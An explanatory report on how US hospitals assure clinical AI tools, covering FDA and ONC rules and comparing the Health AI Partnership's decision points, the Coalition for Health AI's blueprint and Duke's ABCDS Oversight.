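# Three frameworks for assuring clinical AI: the Health AI Partnership, the Coalition for Health AI and Duke's ABCDS Oversight

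## What assurance of clinical AI means and why it falls to hospitals

Assurance of clinical AI means gathering and judging evidence that an AI tool, and the process that produced and runs it, meets stated standards. In the United States, much of this work falls to the hospitals that use the tools, because federal regulators review only some of the software that advises clinicians about their patients. Three frameworks can help hospitals do this work. The Health AI Partnership (HAIP), a group of US health organisations, published eight decision points for adopting AI in 2023. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body that publishes guidance on health AI, issued a blueprint the same year, followed by checklists and playbooks. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has run its own committee and review process, called ABCDS (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support) Oversight,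 since 2021.

### The tools and the basic terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice. The standard example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The software computes a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in each patient's electronic health record, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Similar tools predict kidney injury, deterioration on the ward or readmission after discharge. Hospitals also use AI to read mammograms, pull facts out of long patient records and prepare requests for insurers' approval. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) includes all three uses among its example cases.

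A tool can work well where its developer tested it but badly in another hospital. Suppose an alert catches 80% of the patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 170 alerts, and 80 of them are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have sepsis, the same software raises 114 alerts, and 16 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is 47% in the first hospital and 14% in the second.

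Hospitals guard against this with local validation, which means testing a tool on their own patients and data. They can go further with a silent evaluation, in which the hospital runs the tool on live data, hides the output from clinicians, and compares the predictions with what then happened to the patients. Even a good result may not hold, because patients, data and clinical practice change, and the tool's performance changes with them. This is called drift. If doctors start ordering a blood test earlier in a patient's stay, for instance, a score trained on data from before the change may become less accurate at identifying who is ill.

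### Assurance and its neighbours

The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against the activities they describe, and assurance also examines the processes that produced the statements. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. The paper uses "audit" to mean examining a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, for failures to comply. Assurance covers process as well as outcomes, runs from the first design decisions to routine use, and aims to improve the system. An audit can form a large part of it. For a sepsis alert, an auditor might count the cases the software missed last year. A hospital doing assurance would want that count and would also ask who chose the alert threshold, which patients the developer tested the tool on, and who would notice if the alerts stopped.

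Checking outcomes can reveal a good deal by itself. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is piloting AI in prior authorisation, the approval of a treatment before the programme pays for it. Nonalgorithmic's blog commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. These figures don't show why the AI held those requests back. Finding out would take evidence about how the vendors built and tested it.

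Assurance of process assumes that good process makes for good tools. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this as a widely accepted view and do not try to prove it. They tried their own method on two non-clinical tools, one for tagging documents in a private company and one for allocating housing in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. The assumption is reasonable, but a hospital that has completed every form still needs to look at what happens to its patients.

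They also want the assessor to come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, to limit conflicts of interest. A hospital committee only partly meets that standard, because it is independent of a software vendor but much less independent of colleagues who built a model in-house or of the department that wants to buy one.

Regulation and assurance differ in their legal force and in the questions they address. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls the sale of medical devices, judges a product for its intended use across the whole market. Even after the FDA clears a product, each hospital has to determine whether it has the staff to answer the product's alerts.

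Accreditation is an outside body's judgement that an organisation meets a published standard. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023), which set out HAIP's decision points, describes how this works for medicines that pharmacies mix for individual patients. The FDA inspects only a limited range of these pharmacies. The US Pharmacopeia, a standards body, writes the rules for mixing, and the Joint Commission, an accreditor, certifies pharmacies that follow them. Laboratories are under more pressure to be certified, because only those with federal certification can collect Medicare or Medicaid payments. The paper found no clear and established arrangement of this kind for clinical AI at the time.

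Research ethics approval protects people who take part in studies. In the United States, an institutional review board grants it after weighing the risks to participants and how they will give consent. But hospitals often introduce software as quality improvement, and such projects can fall outside the board's remit. The HAIP team, for example, classed its interviews with 89 professionals as a quality improvement project without human subjects, and the work was exempt from board approval. When a board does approve a study of an AI tool, its approval covers the conduct of the study, not how the tool will perform in routine care afterwards.

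### Why much clinical software bypasses the FDA

Congress left much of the assurance of clinical AI to hospitals when it took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. It did this in section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document issued that January, explains how the agency currently interprets the exclusion.

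Software must pass four tests to qualify. First, it must not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices and similar equipment, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The CITI Program, a provider of research training, summarises the second test as working with medical information, which includes patient data and trusted clinical references, and the third as supporting the clinician's decision without driving it. The fourth test is transparency. The clinician must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it, according to the statutory wording quoted in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington.

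A program that reads mammograms fails the first test, so it is a device. A readmission score that draws on the health record and shows a doctor the factors behind it may pass all four. Software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device. Another reason for the gap, according to the HAIP paper, is that some uses of medical AI may amount to the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

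The line is hard to apply to prediction tools. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support*, compared four products that use live clinical data to give early warning of treatable events. Three, which predict kidney injury, events in intensive care and deterioration on the ward, came under FDA oversight as medical devices. The fourth, a sepsis model from the health-record vendor Epic, ran in hundreds of US hospitals without FDA clearance, although the FDA had placed another company's sepsis detector in Class II, its moderate-to-high risk category. An independent evaluation in 2021 found that Epic's model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

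Zhang and colleagues doubt that a recommendation is safer than a decision. A wrong flag can lead a doctor to delay care, and staff who see many wrong flags learn to ignore the right ones. A clinician at the bedside also cannot detect bias caused by race or ethnicity data missing from the model's training. These are good objections, especially to the fourth test, which assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. A clinician on a busy ward may not have time to look at that basis, and looking would not reveal some faults.

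They propose regulating the organisation instead of each algorithm, though they concede that this lies outside the FDA's traditional scope. A regulator would check whether a hospital and its supplier have sound digital infrastructure, a working relationship, quality systems for every stage of a tool's life, trained staff, and records open to outside review. No US regulator has such a remit over hospitals' use of AI. The three frameworks set much the same requirements for hospitals, but without legal force.

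The FDA has since reduced its oversight further. On 6 January 2026 it replaced its 2022 guidance, which critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had said imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the agency will ease enforcement of device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes similar leniency for certain prediction software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the new guidance without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They quote the commissioner's stated aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

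Enforcement discretion of this kind does not change the law. A product can still meet the definition of a device even if the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for devices. A hospital buyer can therefore infer less than before from the fact that a tool is lawfully on the market, and should ask directly whether the FDA has reviewed it.

### The federal transparency rule and its repeal

A second federal rule briefly filled part of this gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for exchanging health data. In December 2023 ONC finalised HTI-1, a broad rule mainly about data exchange and patients' access to their records. The trade news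 outlet Healthcare Dive reported at the time that one provision set transparency requirements for AI in health software.

From January 2025 the rule required developers to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These covered the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its training data, its known hazards and weaknesses, its validation and measured performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People in the field call a document containing this kind of information a model card. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a briefing on the later repeal proposal, explains that these duties applied only to predictive tools supplied as part of certified health IT. They never covered models that hospitals built for themselves.

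ONC has now repealed these requirements. It proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a plan to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and adopted it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the final rule stopped well short of the overhaul ONC first proposed, and *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) counted 14 criteria cut and seven revised. The rule still removes model cards and, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), ends federal checks on how developers manage risk and watch for drift. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department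 of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Nonalgorithmic sets out ONC's three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers of model cards are hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, who consult the cards before a tool goes live.

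That objection is strong, because evidence about bedside use is a poor measure of how useful the cards were to a committee. The appeal to the FDA is weaker still. Much of the software falls outside the FDA's definition of a device, and the FDA had loosened its policy nine months earlier. For software outside that definition, the main remaining federal check is the rule against discrimination, but a tool can treat all groups of patients equally while being wrong about most patients.

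The loss is limited, however. HTI-1 required developers to disclose how well a tool performed but set no minimum for that performance. A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its purchase contract and again at each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. But a hospital that lacks the leverage or knowledge to ask for them is no longer assured of getting them.

### Three frameworks with common roots

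The three frameworks are different types of document and need to be judged differently. HAIP describes how organisations make decisions. Its researchers interviewed 89 professionals, 70 of them from the partnership's own member sites, and sorted the responses into eight decision points with the practices that interviewees recommended. CHAI's blueprint sets out principles that trustworthy health AI should satisfy and proposes institutions to support them. ABCDS Oversight is a procedure in use at one hospital system, Duke. Teams must submit evidence at checkpoints before their tools can move to the next stage. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that Duke was managing 52 models under this procedure.

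Many of the same people worked on the three frameworks. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation led HAIP, and six of the HAIP paper's sixteen authors worked there, with a seventh at Duke University Medical Center. Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, co-founded CHAI. He also led the creation of the ABCDS committee and co-chairs it. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, founding director of ABCDS Oversight, was one of the five principal writers of CHAI's 2024 guide and advised the coalition from 2024 to 2025. Armando Bedoya, first author of the ABCDS paper, sat on one of the guide's workgroups. Suresh Balu co-wrote both the HAIP and ABCDS papers. Balu, Pencina and Economou-Zavlanos also co-wrote a review of best practices for local oversight (Lin, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), published in *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support*. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded both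 HAIP and the meetings that led to CHAI's blueprint.

None of this is improper, and it is hardly surprising in a small field, but it makes the frameworks' agreement weaker evidence that their recommendations are right. Suppose a practice has a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and a competent group would recommend it 80% of the time if it is worthwhile and 40% of the time if it isn't. One group's recommendation raises the chance to 67%, and recommendations from three independent groups raise it to 89%. If the same people wrote all three documents, the chance stays at 67%.

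The truth is somewhere between those two figures. HAIP recruited twelve organisations besides Duke Health, ten of them in health care, and interviewed 19 experts from outside health care organisations. CHAI's workgroups drew on dozens of people from other institutions. But CHAI intended its guide to merge existing guidance into one framework, so some of the overlap with earlier documents is deliberate.

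Support from people with no part in any of the three frameworks counts for more. In 2022, before HAIP and CHAI had published, Zhang and colleagues in London, Boston and Australia also called for quality systems across a tool's whole life, staff training and continued monitoring. However, their proposal included no results from hospitals that had tried it.

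## The Health AI Partnership's eight decision points

Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the law firm DLA Piper and the University of California, Berkeley founded HAIP. They planned a 12-month project to record what health organisations were already doing with AI and turn it into a free online curriculum, according to the launch announcement, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership*. The main result was a list of eight decisions that an organisation faces between noticing a problem and retiring the tool it adopted to solve it.

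### How HAIP made the list

In April 2022 HAIP recruited eleven health care organisations and two others. Six of the eleven were large academic health systems, including Duke, Michigan Medicine and NewYork-Presbyterian. Two more, Kaiser Permanente and the Mayo Clinic, operate in several regions of the country. The remaining three were a North Carolina health plan for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and two non-profit technology suppliers, OCHIN and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation (PCCI). The suppliers support community health centres and safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who have little or no insurance. No small independent hospital or rural clinic was itself a partner.

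The work began with seven online design sessions, which the consultancy IDEO.org ran over six weeks in July and August 2022. In these sessions, health system leaders and AI ethics experts tried out drafts of possible guidance. Kim and colleagues, whose 2023 paper describes the whole study, report that leaders wanted a common standard for buying AI but that each institution had its own resources and difficulties. Without a shared framework, the interests of the people involved in a purchase tended to outweigh safety and fairness. Leaders already approached new technology as a series of decisions, so the designers drafted a paper prototype around a series of mock decisions.

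The interviews ran from April 2022 to January 2023. Of the 70 interviewees from partner sites, 34 had technical jobs, such as data scientist or IT leader, 19 worked in operations, 12 had clinical roles and five dealt with regulation. Among the 19 outside experts, ten specialised in bias, three in ethics and three in community engagement. The researchers did not recruit patients as a group, although a community representative helped to lead the project and co-wrote the paper. The design sessions had already shown that patients and communities had no part in hospitals' decisions about AI.

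Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the stages of procurement, development, clinical integration and later management. The researchers analysed the transcripts with a modified form of grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled passages with short codes, grouped the most frequent and significant codes into themes, and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes.

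They then arranged the themes using the decision-point structure from the design sessions. The interviews therefore supplied the content of the eight points, but the stages and the idea of a series of decisions came first. The order of the list is a way to present the material, not evidence that hospitals make the decisions in that order.

### Choosing a problem, then a product

The first decision is which problem to work on and whether AI can help solve it. In some organisations frontline staff raised problems from their daily work, and in others executives chose areas for investment. Interviewees wanted frontline staff involved in either case, because those staff know the setting where the problem arises. They also recommended involving members of underserved communities from the start, though they described this as an aspiration. They advised teams to distinguish the people who will use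 a tool from those who will benefit from it. For instance, a ward nurse may do the extra work of answering alerts while the intensive care unit benefits.

Interviewees worried most about purchases that began with a vendor. One described faculty members with company connections bringing AI products into their own departments, sometimes without a proper risk or security assessment and without the central team knowing until later. Some organisations had set up enterprise-wide committees to prevent this. The problem also arose outside HAIP's partners. *Organizational Governance of AI* (Hasan and Sendak, 2024), a presentation by two members of the Duke team behind HAIP, quotes a technical employee at an institution whose AI governance the team helped to redesign. The employee said colleagues went out to buy products "without even understanding the problem".

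A review of a finished product can easily miss this fault. A committee can establish that a readmission score is accurate, fair and secure without asking whether the hospital has nurses free to visit the patients it flags, and an accurate score is of little use if no nurse can visit them.

Organisations also have to rank their problems. Interviewees mentioned the severity of the condition, the number of patients affected, urgency and feasibility. One summed up the criteria as "harm, heat and heart", meaning evidence of poor results, pressure to act, and stories that move people. Interviewees also warned that wealthy departments such as radiology and cardiology could get their problems solved before those of paediatrics or women's health. Hasan and Sendak illustrate this decision with Duke's innovation institute, which chooses projects through an annual competition. Leaders name four or five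 priorities, staff submit proposals, about 20 teams make an oral pitch, and about ten projects go ahead.

Interviewees advised teams to check that a problem needs AI before looking for a product. Many had seen simple decision logic work with fewer resources and greater transparency. For example, a rule that flags every patient whose blood pressure falls below a set level needs no training data, and any nurse can see why it produced an alert. Interviewees also wanted each tool to have a narrow, well-defined use. Staff who see a tool solve one problem may apply it to another without realising that the model needs retraining, according to Digital Health Insights' *5 practical steps to successful clinical AI deployment* (2026), which summarises a 2026 report by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation.

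The second decision is whether an AI product is a workable part of the solution, and if so whether to build or buy it. Interviewees wanted clinical, operational and technical specialists to agree on this with any committee responsible for AI. One ethics expert suggested adding an ethicist, who might notice failures that people with narrower responsibilities would miss. The group has to establish whether the organisation has the money, staff, data and computer systems the tool requires. The data work alone can be extensive, and Hasan and Sendak report that one Duke project to predict sepsis in children involved 389 checks that the data were complete, correctly formatted and plausible.

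Organisations tended to build a model when they found no suitable product on the market or distrusted those available. Building let them see fully how the model worked. They bought when a valid product existed or when they lacked the data and expertise to make one. Buying left staff free to concentrate on implementation, where interviewees thought they had most to learn, but it was not always cheaper, because adapting a product to a new site costs money. Organisations carried legal risk whether they built or bought.

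Buyers deciding whether to purchase a product had particular difficulty finding out whether it performed equally well for different groups of patients and whether anyone had validated it on a population like theirs. Vendors often did not have this information or would not share it, and the eight decision points gave buyers no way to compel vendors to provide it.

### Defining success and redesigning the work

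The third decision is what the hospital will count as success. Kim and colleagues distinguish measures of the model, such as the share of cases it catches, from measures of the organisation's goals, such as better outcomes for patients, lower costs or less work for staff. A tool can do well on the first kind and fail on the second. Interviewees found it hard to reconcile the aims of different groups, since clinicians might want a better quality of life for patients while managers wanted fewer readmissions. Interviewees also wanted results broken down by demographic group.

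One expert on bias recommended looking at the false negative rate, the share of ill patients whom a tool misses, at the alert threshold the hospital intends to use. This rate shows "who needs something, and who isn't getting it". The advice is sensible, but hospitals should also look at the number needed to evaluate, which Hasan and Sendak use. This is the number of flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the condition, and it equals one divided by the positive predictive value. The sepsis alert in the earlier example misses 20% of cases in both hospitals, but staff would have to assess about two patients per true case where sepsis is common and about seven where it is rare. A committee that set only a limit on missed cases would treat the two hospitals alike.

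Setting these measures before launch also limits hindsight. A team that chooses its measures afterwards can pick whichever ones improved.

The fourth decision is how the work will change: who will see the tool's output, where it will appear and what they will do next. Interviewees thought end users had to help design this, because developers often know little about the existing routine. One described software that completed triage notes in an emergency department. Its suggestions were accurate, but clinicians used it less than expected because it didn't fit the way they worked. Another interviewee objected to a model that needed a measure of cognitive decline that nurses did not always record. The developers would have added an alert telling nurses to enter it every shift, giving them a new task just to supply the model with data.

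HAIP's advice on redesigning workflows is not entirely consistent. The interviewees proposed keeping the new workflow close to the existing one, to limit disruption. Hasan and Sendak's heading for the same decision is "Don't rely on existing workflows", and they quote a rapid-response nurse who welcomed a completely new job title and responsibility. Both approaches can be right, depending on the tool. An unobtrusive score in the health record may need little change, while an alert that requires someone to act within the hour may need a new role. Because the choice affects staffing, a hospital should make it before signing a contract.

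### From testing to retirement

The fifth decision is whether to put the tool into clinical use or abandon it. Interviewees recommended checking data quality, running the tool silently on live data and defining which patients it should cover. They insisted that clinicians take part, because the administrators who usually evaluated algorithms knew too little about patient care. They also wanted organisations to be willing to stop at any point. A regulation expert, however, described most health systems' reasoning about new features in their record software as "Sounds like it's useful. Let's go for it," and doubted that they formally reviewed these features before switching them on.

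If the hospital proceeds, its sixth decision is how to introduce the tool. Staff need to know when it will arrive, how to use it, where to get help and how to report problems. Interviewees found that staff listened more to trusted clinical colleagues than to general announcements. Training should suit each person's role, and one interviewee thought simulated cases would teach best. It is harder to get clinicians to trust a tool enough to use it but not so much that they stop checking it. The regulation expert doubted that this balance could last, since doctors stop checking a tool that is nearly always right and ignore one that is often wrong.

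The seventh decision concerns what to monitor, how often, and who is responsible. Interviewees distinguished between the technical performance of the model, its continued use by staff, and the results for patients. They favoured a central group with its own resources and joint responsibility among clinical, technical and statistical staff. They said that in practice nobody was clearly responsible for this work, and that monitoring ranged from round-the-clock to once every three years.

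The last decision is whether to update the tool or retire it. The same clinical, technical and operational staff need to be involved, because a model changes the care around it and retraining alone may not fix it. Interviewees would consider retiring a tool if it became unsafe, performed poorly, lost its funding or had a better replacement. Many had never updated or retired a model. In one of the few examples, some organisations stopped using software for managing hospital capacity after the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic.

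### A list without a pass mark

Interviewees described both what their organisations do and what they would like them to do. The advice on silent evaluation draws on experience, but most of the advice on retiring tools comes from people who had not yet had to do it. Kim and colleagues make this distinction plain in the text, but a hospital that takes only the eight headings from the paper will miss it. The paper also rarely states how many interviewees held a view. The researchers did not compare patients' outcomes between hospitals that followed a practice and those that did not, so the study is weak evidence of what works, though it is good evidence of what informed people at large institutions considered important.

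The later Commonwealth Fund report also favours involving staff early, redesigning workflows and testing tools in the background. Its support for these recommendations is not fully independent, because the organisations it draws on include Duke, Mayo and PCCI, all original HAIP partners. Its inclusion of Vanderbilt Health is more useful because Vanderbilt was not an original partner.

A bigger limitation is that the list sets no minimum standards and doesn't specify what evidence is required. One hospital could monitor a sepsis alert continuously and another could check it every three years, and both could say they had dealt with monitoring. Interviewees complained that they had no standard way to decide whether to launch a tool or abandon it, and the list includes that decision without providing a standard for making it. A hospital can use the eight points to organise its decisions, but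 it has to find the standards needed for assurance elsewhere.

There is a good case for leaving out thresholds. A sepsis alert and a program that drafts clinical notes cannot share a performance threshold, and a clinic without a data scientist cannot produce the same evidence as Duke. A threshold strict enough to be useful at one site might be impossible to meet or irrelevant at another. Leaders in the design sessions also readily accepted a structure based on decisions. This matters because hospitals can ignore voluntary guidance that doesn't suit them.

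The points have also helped to find gaps. The Duke team interviewed 12 people about the institution whose governance it helped to redesign. Hasan and Sendak report that the institution had strong data systems and clinicians who actively helped design workflows, but no clear evidence-based reason for adopting AI. It also did little to define success, lacked internal validation and had no systematic way to update or retire a tool. A clinician there said that there was no procedure for a 5% drop in performance. A test of any single product would have missed most of these faults.

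The team recommended a governance process that was based on the eight points and filled gaps in the list. A committee would register every AI product, decide which ones needed full review, and approve each in turn for silent evaluation, clinical use and continued use. Before silent evaluation, for example, a project team would have to submit its performance targets, the results of tests on past data and its plans for integration. So a hospital can turn the points into requirements, but it needs people who know how to do it, who in this case came from Duke.

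The way that design divides responsibility is questionable. The committee would judge safety, performance and equity, while the department that wanted the tool would judge clinical need, the business problem and the burden on staff. Departments know most about these matters, but they also have the strongest interest in the answer to the most important early question, and HAIP's interviewees had warned that they could bring in products through personal connections. The committee should at least ask to see the department's reasoning.

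### Guides and practical help since 2023

In May 2023, HAIP published free practical guides on its website, based on the interview findings. By April 2024 there were 31. Smith explains in *Health care AI is here*, an article for the American Medical Association, that each guide starts with why an issue matters and then gives the steps for dealing with it. Under the first decision, for example, separate guides cover finding problems across the organisation, ranking them and judging whether a technical approach is suitable. The guides apply both to tools that hospitals build and to those they buy. Mark Sendak, one of HAIP's leaders, expected readers to consult them briefly when a difficulty arose instead of reading them through.

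In August of that year, HAIP published tables matching its practices to other standards, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*. In October it released HEAAL, a procedure for assessing a tool's effect on health inequities. The Moore Foundation then funded a two-year second phase to widen participation and keep the guidance current. By March 2024 the network had more than 22 organisations, according to Health AI Partnership slides (2024).

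Written guidance is of limited use to a clinic with nobody to carry it out, so HAIP created the Practice Network, a 12-month programme that helps organisations apply the eight decision points. HAIP chose five members by competitive application. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) lists them as the Health Center of Southeast Texas, the Community-University Health Care Center in Minnesota, North Country HealthCare in Arizona, San Ysidro Health in California and WakeMed. They received monthly office hours with Mayo and DLA Piper and mentoring from Kaiser Permanente. The original study had reached these kinds of provider mainly through intermediaries.

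San Ysidro's project shows the value of starting with a problem. About 12% of its patients have diabetes, and only 47% of them were getting screened for the eye disease that diabetes can cause, which has no early symptoms but responds to early treatment. San Ysidro planned to use AI to screen patients during primary care visits, so that they would not need a separate specialist appointment. An earlier attempt at AI had failed. Sonia Tucker, its vice-president for population health, told the forum, "We were not ready. It wasn't the vendor, it was us." San Ysidro had since won the support of its chief executive and set up governance for AI and data.

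North Country had more basic difficulties. It runs 13 small clinics in northern Arizona and wanted to pilot an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from a patient's conversation with a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reported in 2025 that the clinics lost their internet connection almost daily and that the supplier of their health-record software would soon stop supporting it. The chief information officer and the compliance director had both left since the programme began. When staff started on AI governance, they found they first had to fix their data governance. The eight decision points assume much that a rural clinic may not have.

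HAIP was helping five organisations in a country with about 1,600 community health centres and more than 6,000 hospitals. Sendak estimated that at least 90% of these centres and hospitals lacked the necessary expertise and infrastructure. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (2025) proposes a national network in which better-equipped institutions and specialist firms support smaller providers, modelled on the federally supported centres that helped rural providers adopt electronic records and telemedicine. HAIP has begun a pilot, but a national network would need public money. HAIP continues to reach safety-net providers through a monthly webinar series run with other organisations, and the Center for Care Innovations' *AI in Action* lists a session for August 2026.

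HAIP has also addressed the buyers' complaint about missing evidence. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* reported in April 2026 on a free list of information health systems should request from vendors. It covers a product's intended use, performance, compliance and data handling, the requirements and full cost of integration, and the vendor's duties after launch. Sendak argued that model cards give clinicians a useful summary but contain too little information for a purchasing decision. But the list is voluntary, and a small clinic has little power to insist on answers.

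Sendak now has a commercial interest in these decisions. In 2025 he founded Vega Health, a company that helps health systems choose and monitor AI tools, as Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025) reported. Its marketplace was to open with about a dozen models from Duke, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth*, and it has since added five from PCCI. A 2026 speaker biography, Hamad Medical Corporation's *Dr. Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, lists him as both Vega's chief executive and a co-leader of HAIP. The eight decision points predate the company by two years, and the disclosure list would apply equally to Vega's products. But hospitals that use HAIP's newer advice on buying AI should be aware that one of its leaders runs a company that sells AI tools.

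## The Coalition for Health AI's blueprint and the checklists that followed it

While HAIP's researchers started from the choices that hospitals make, CHAI's members started from the tool and tried to agree on the qualities that make one trustworthy. The 24-page *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare*, dated 4 April 2023, sets out these qualities and summarises a year of discussion among health systems, universities and companies. The companies included Google, Microsoft and Optum, so businesses that sell health AI helped to define what its buyers should expect. Six federal bodies, including the FDA and ONC, sent observers.

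Researchers already had many checklists for reporting trials of AI, judging published models and finding bias, but few guides helped a hospital assess a clinical tool as a whole. CHAI's members feared that competing approaches would leave developers and hospitals unsure which to follow. They also had reason to worry about the tools, because a review cited in the blueprint examined 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias.

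### Seven elements of a trustworthy tool

CHAI based the blueprint on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Under the framework's four functions, organisations map the setting in which a tool will work, measure its risks, manage those risks by directing resources to them, and govern the whole process with policies and clear responsibilities. The blueprint covers these functions in a paragraph. Most of its first half concerns seven qualities of a trustworthy system, with NIST's definitions adapted to health care. A hospital should consider all seven when it decides to deploy a tool and each time it reviews that decision.

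The blueprint gives the most space to "useful". NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation of trustworthy AI, but a tool can have both and still help nobody. CHAI therefore made validity and reliability one part of usefulness and required a useful tool to be testable, usable and beneficial as well.

A tool is valid if there is objective evidence that it is accurate, works in its setting and achieves its intended purpose. It is reliable if it performs its function without failure for a defined period under stated conditions. A sepsis alert might stop being reliable when the laboratory replaces an instrument and the results change slightly. The blueprint also notes that staff expectations can cause problems, which is less obvious. After an update, clinicians may still read the scores as they did under the old version, or as colleagues taught them to. Some failures are too rare for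 one hospital to recognise as a pattern, so CHAI wanted hospitals to report problems centrally and learn from one another.

A tool is testable if people can check whether it meets all the standards for trustworthy AI, including those for safety and fairness. Checks should happen at every level, from national regulators to single hospital units, and continue throughout the tool's life. Even an accurate sepsis score does badly on testability if the vendor will not let a hospital run it on past patients.

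Usability means that people can do what they need to with the output, quickly and to their satisfaction. The blueprint favours simple models and, for matters that are not urgent, batched alerts that clinicians can review when they have time. It also acknowledges that explanations can make a tool harder to use, so usability can conflict with explainability, another of the seven elements. The blueprint leaves hospitals to balance the two.

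A tool is beneficial if it improves its intended outcome, and health overall, by more than any harm it does. To judge this, a hospital must know how well it performs without the tool. CHAI accepts randomised trials as the preferred test of a new clinical intervention, but notes that researchers developed them for drugs and devices and that they do not always suit software. It expects hospitals to work through a series of smaller evaluations first.

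A tool can meet some of the four parts of usefulness and fail others. A sepsis alert may predict sepsis correctly every month, be fully open to the hospital for testing and be easy for nurses to read, yet bring no benefit because doctors have already started treatment in most of the cases it flags.

The other six elements get less space:

- **Safe.** The tool does not put life or health at risk. At a minimum, outcomes should be no worse than they were without it. One known danger is automation bias, which is uncritical acceptance of a computer's suggestion.
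- **Accountable and transparent.** The people who develop, deploy and maintain the tool are responsible for keeping it open to audit, limiting harm and reporting problems. Those who use it, or whose data go into it, can get information about it.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** An explainable tool is one whose workings people can describe. An interpretable tool is one whose output they can understand in relation to its purpose. A doctor who knows only how a score works in general may be unable to tell what went wrong for the patient in the next bed.
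- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The tool does not add to any group's risk of worse performance or outcomes. Bias can come from institutions and their past practices, from unrepresentative data, or from the way people interpret the output. The blueprint gives the example of an American Samoan patient, whose group may be too small in the training data for anyone to know how well the model works for it.
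- **Secure and resilient.** The tool keeps out unauthorised users. It also withstands unexpected events, or at least fails safely.
- **Privacy-enhanced.** The tool protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity. In the United States, the main rules on patients' data come from HIPAA, the 1996 health information law.

These elements overlap a good deal. For example, the blueprint warns under "safe" that neglecting fairness or accountability can make any model unsafe, and "testable" covers most of the other qualities. A committee can use the seven elements as discussion headings, but adding up a tool's scores on each would count some faults several times.

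### A plan for instructions

Much of the blueprint describes a future "assurance standards guide". Its sections on usefulness, safety and transparency repeatedly list what the guide should or could contain. The safety section, for example, calls for the guide to define how to measure safety and who should record the results, but doesn't define either. The blueprint also leaves open how often to update a model, who should measure usability and what a hospital should do when a model fails a test.

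The blueprint includes some direct advice. Hospitals should validate models locally, or at least under local conditions, decide in advance what they will do if monitoring finds a problem, and check for bias before and after deployment. But a committee that had only the blueprint when considering a sepsis alert would know to test the alert on its own patients without knowing how many to include, how long to run the test or what result would be good enough.

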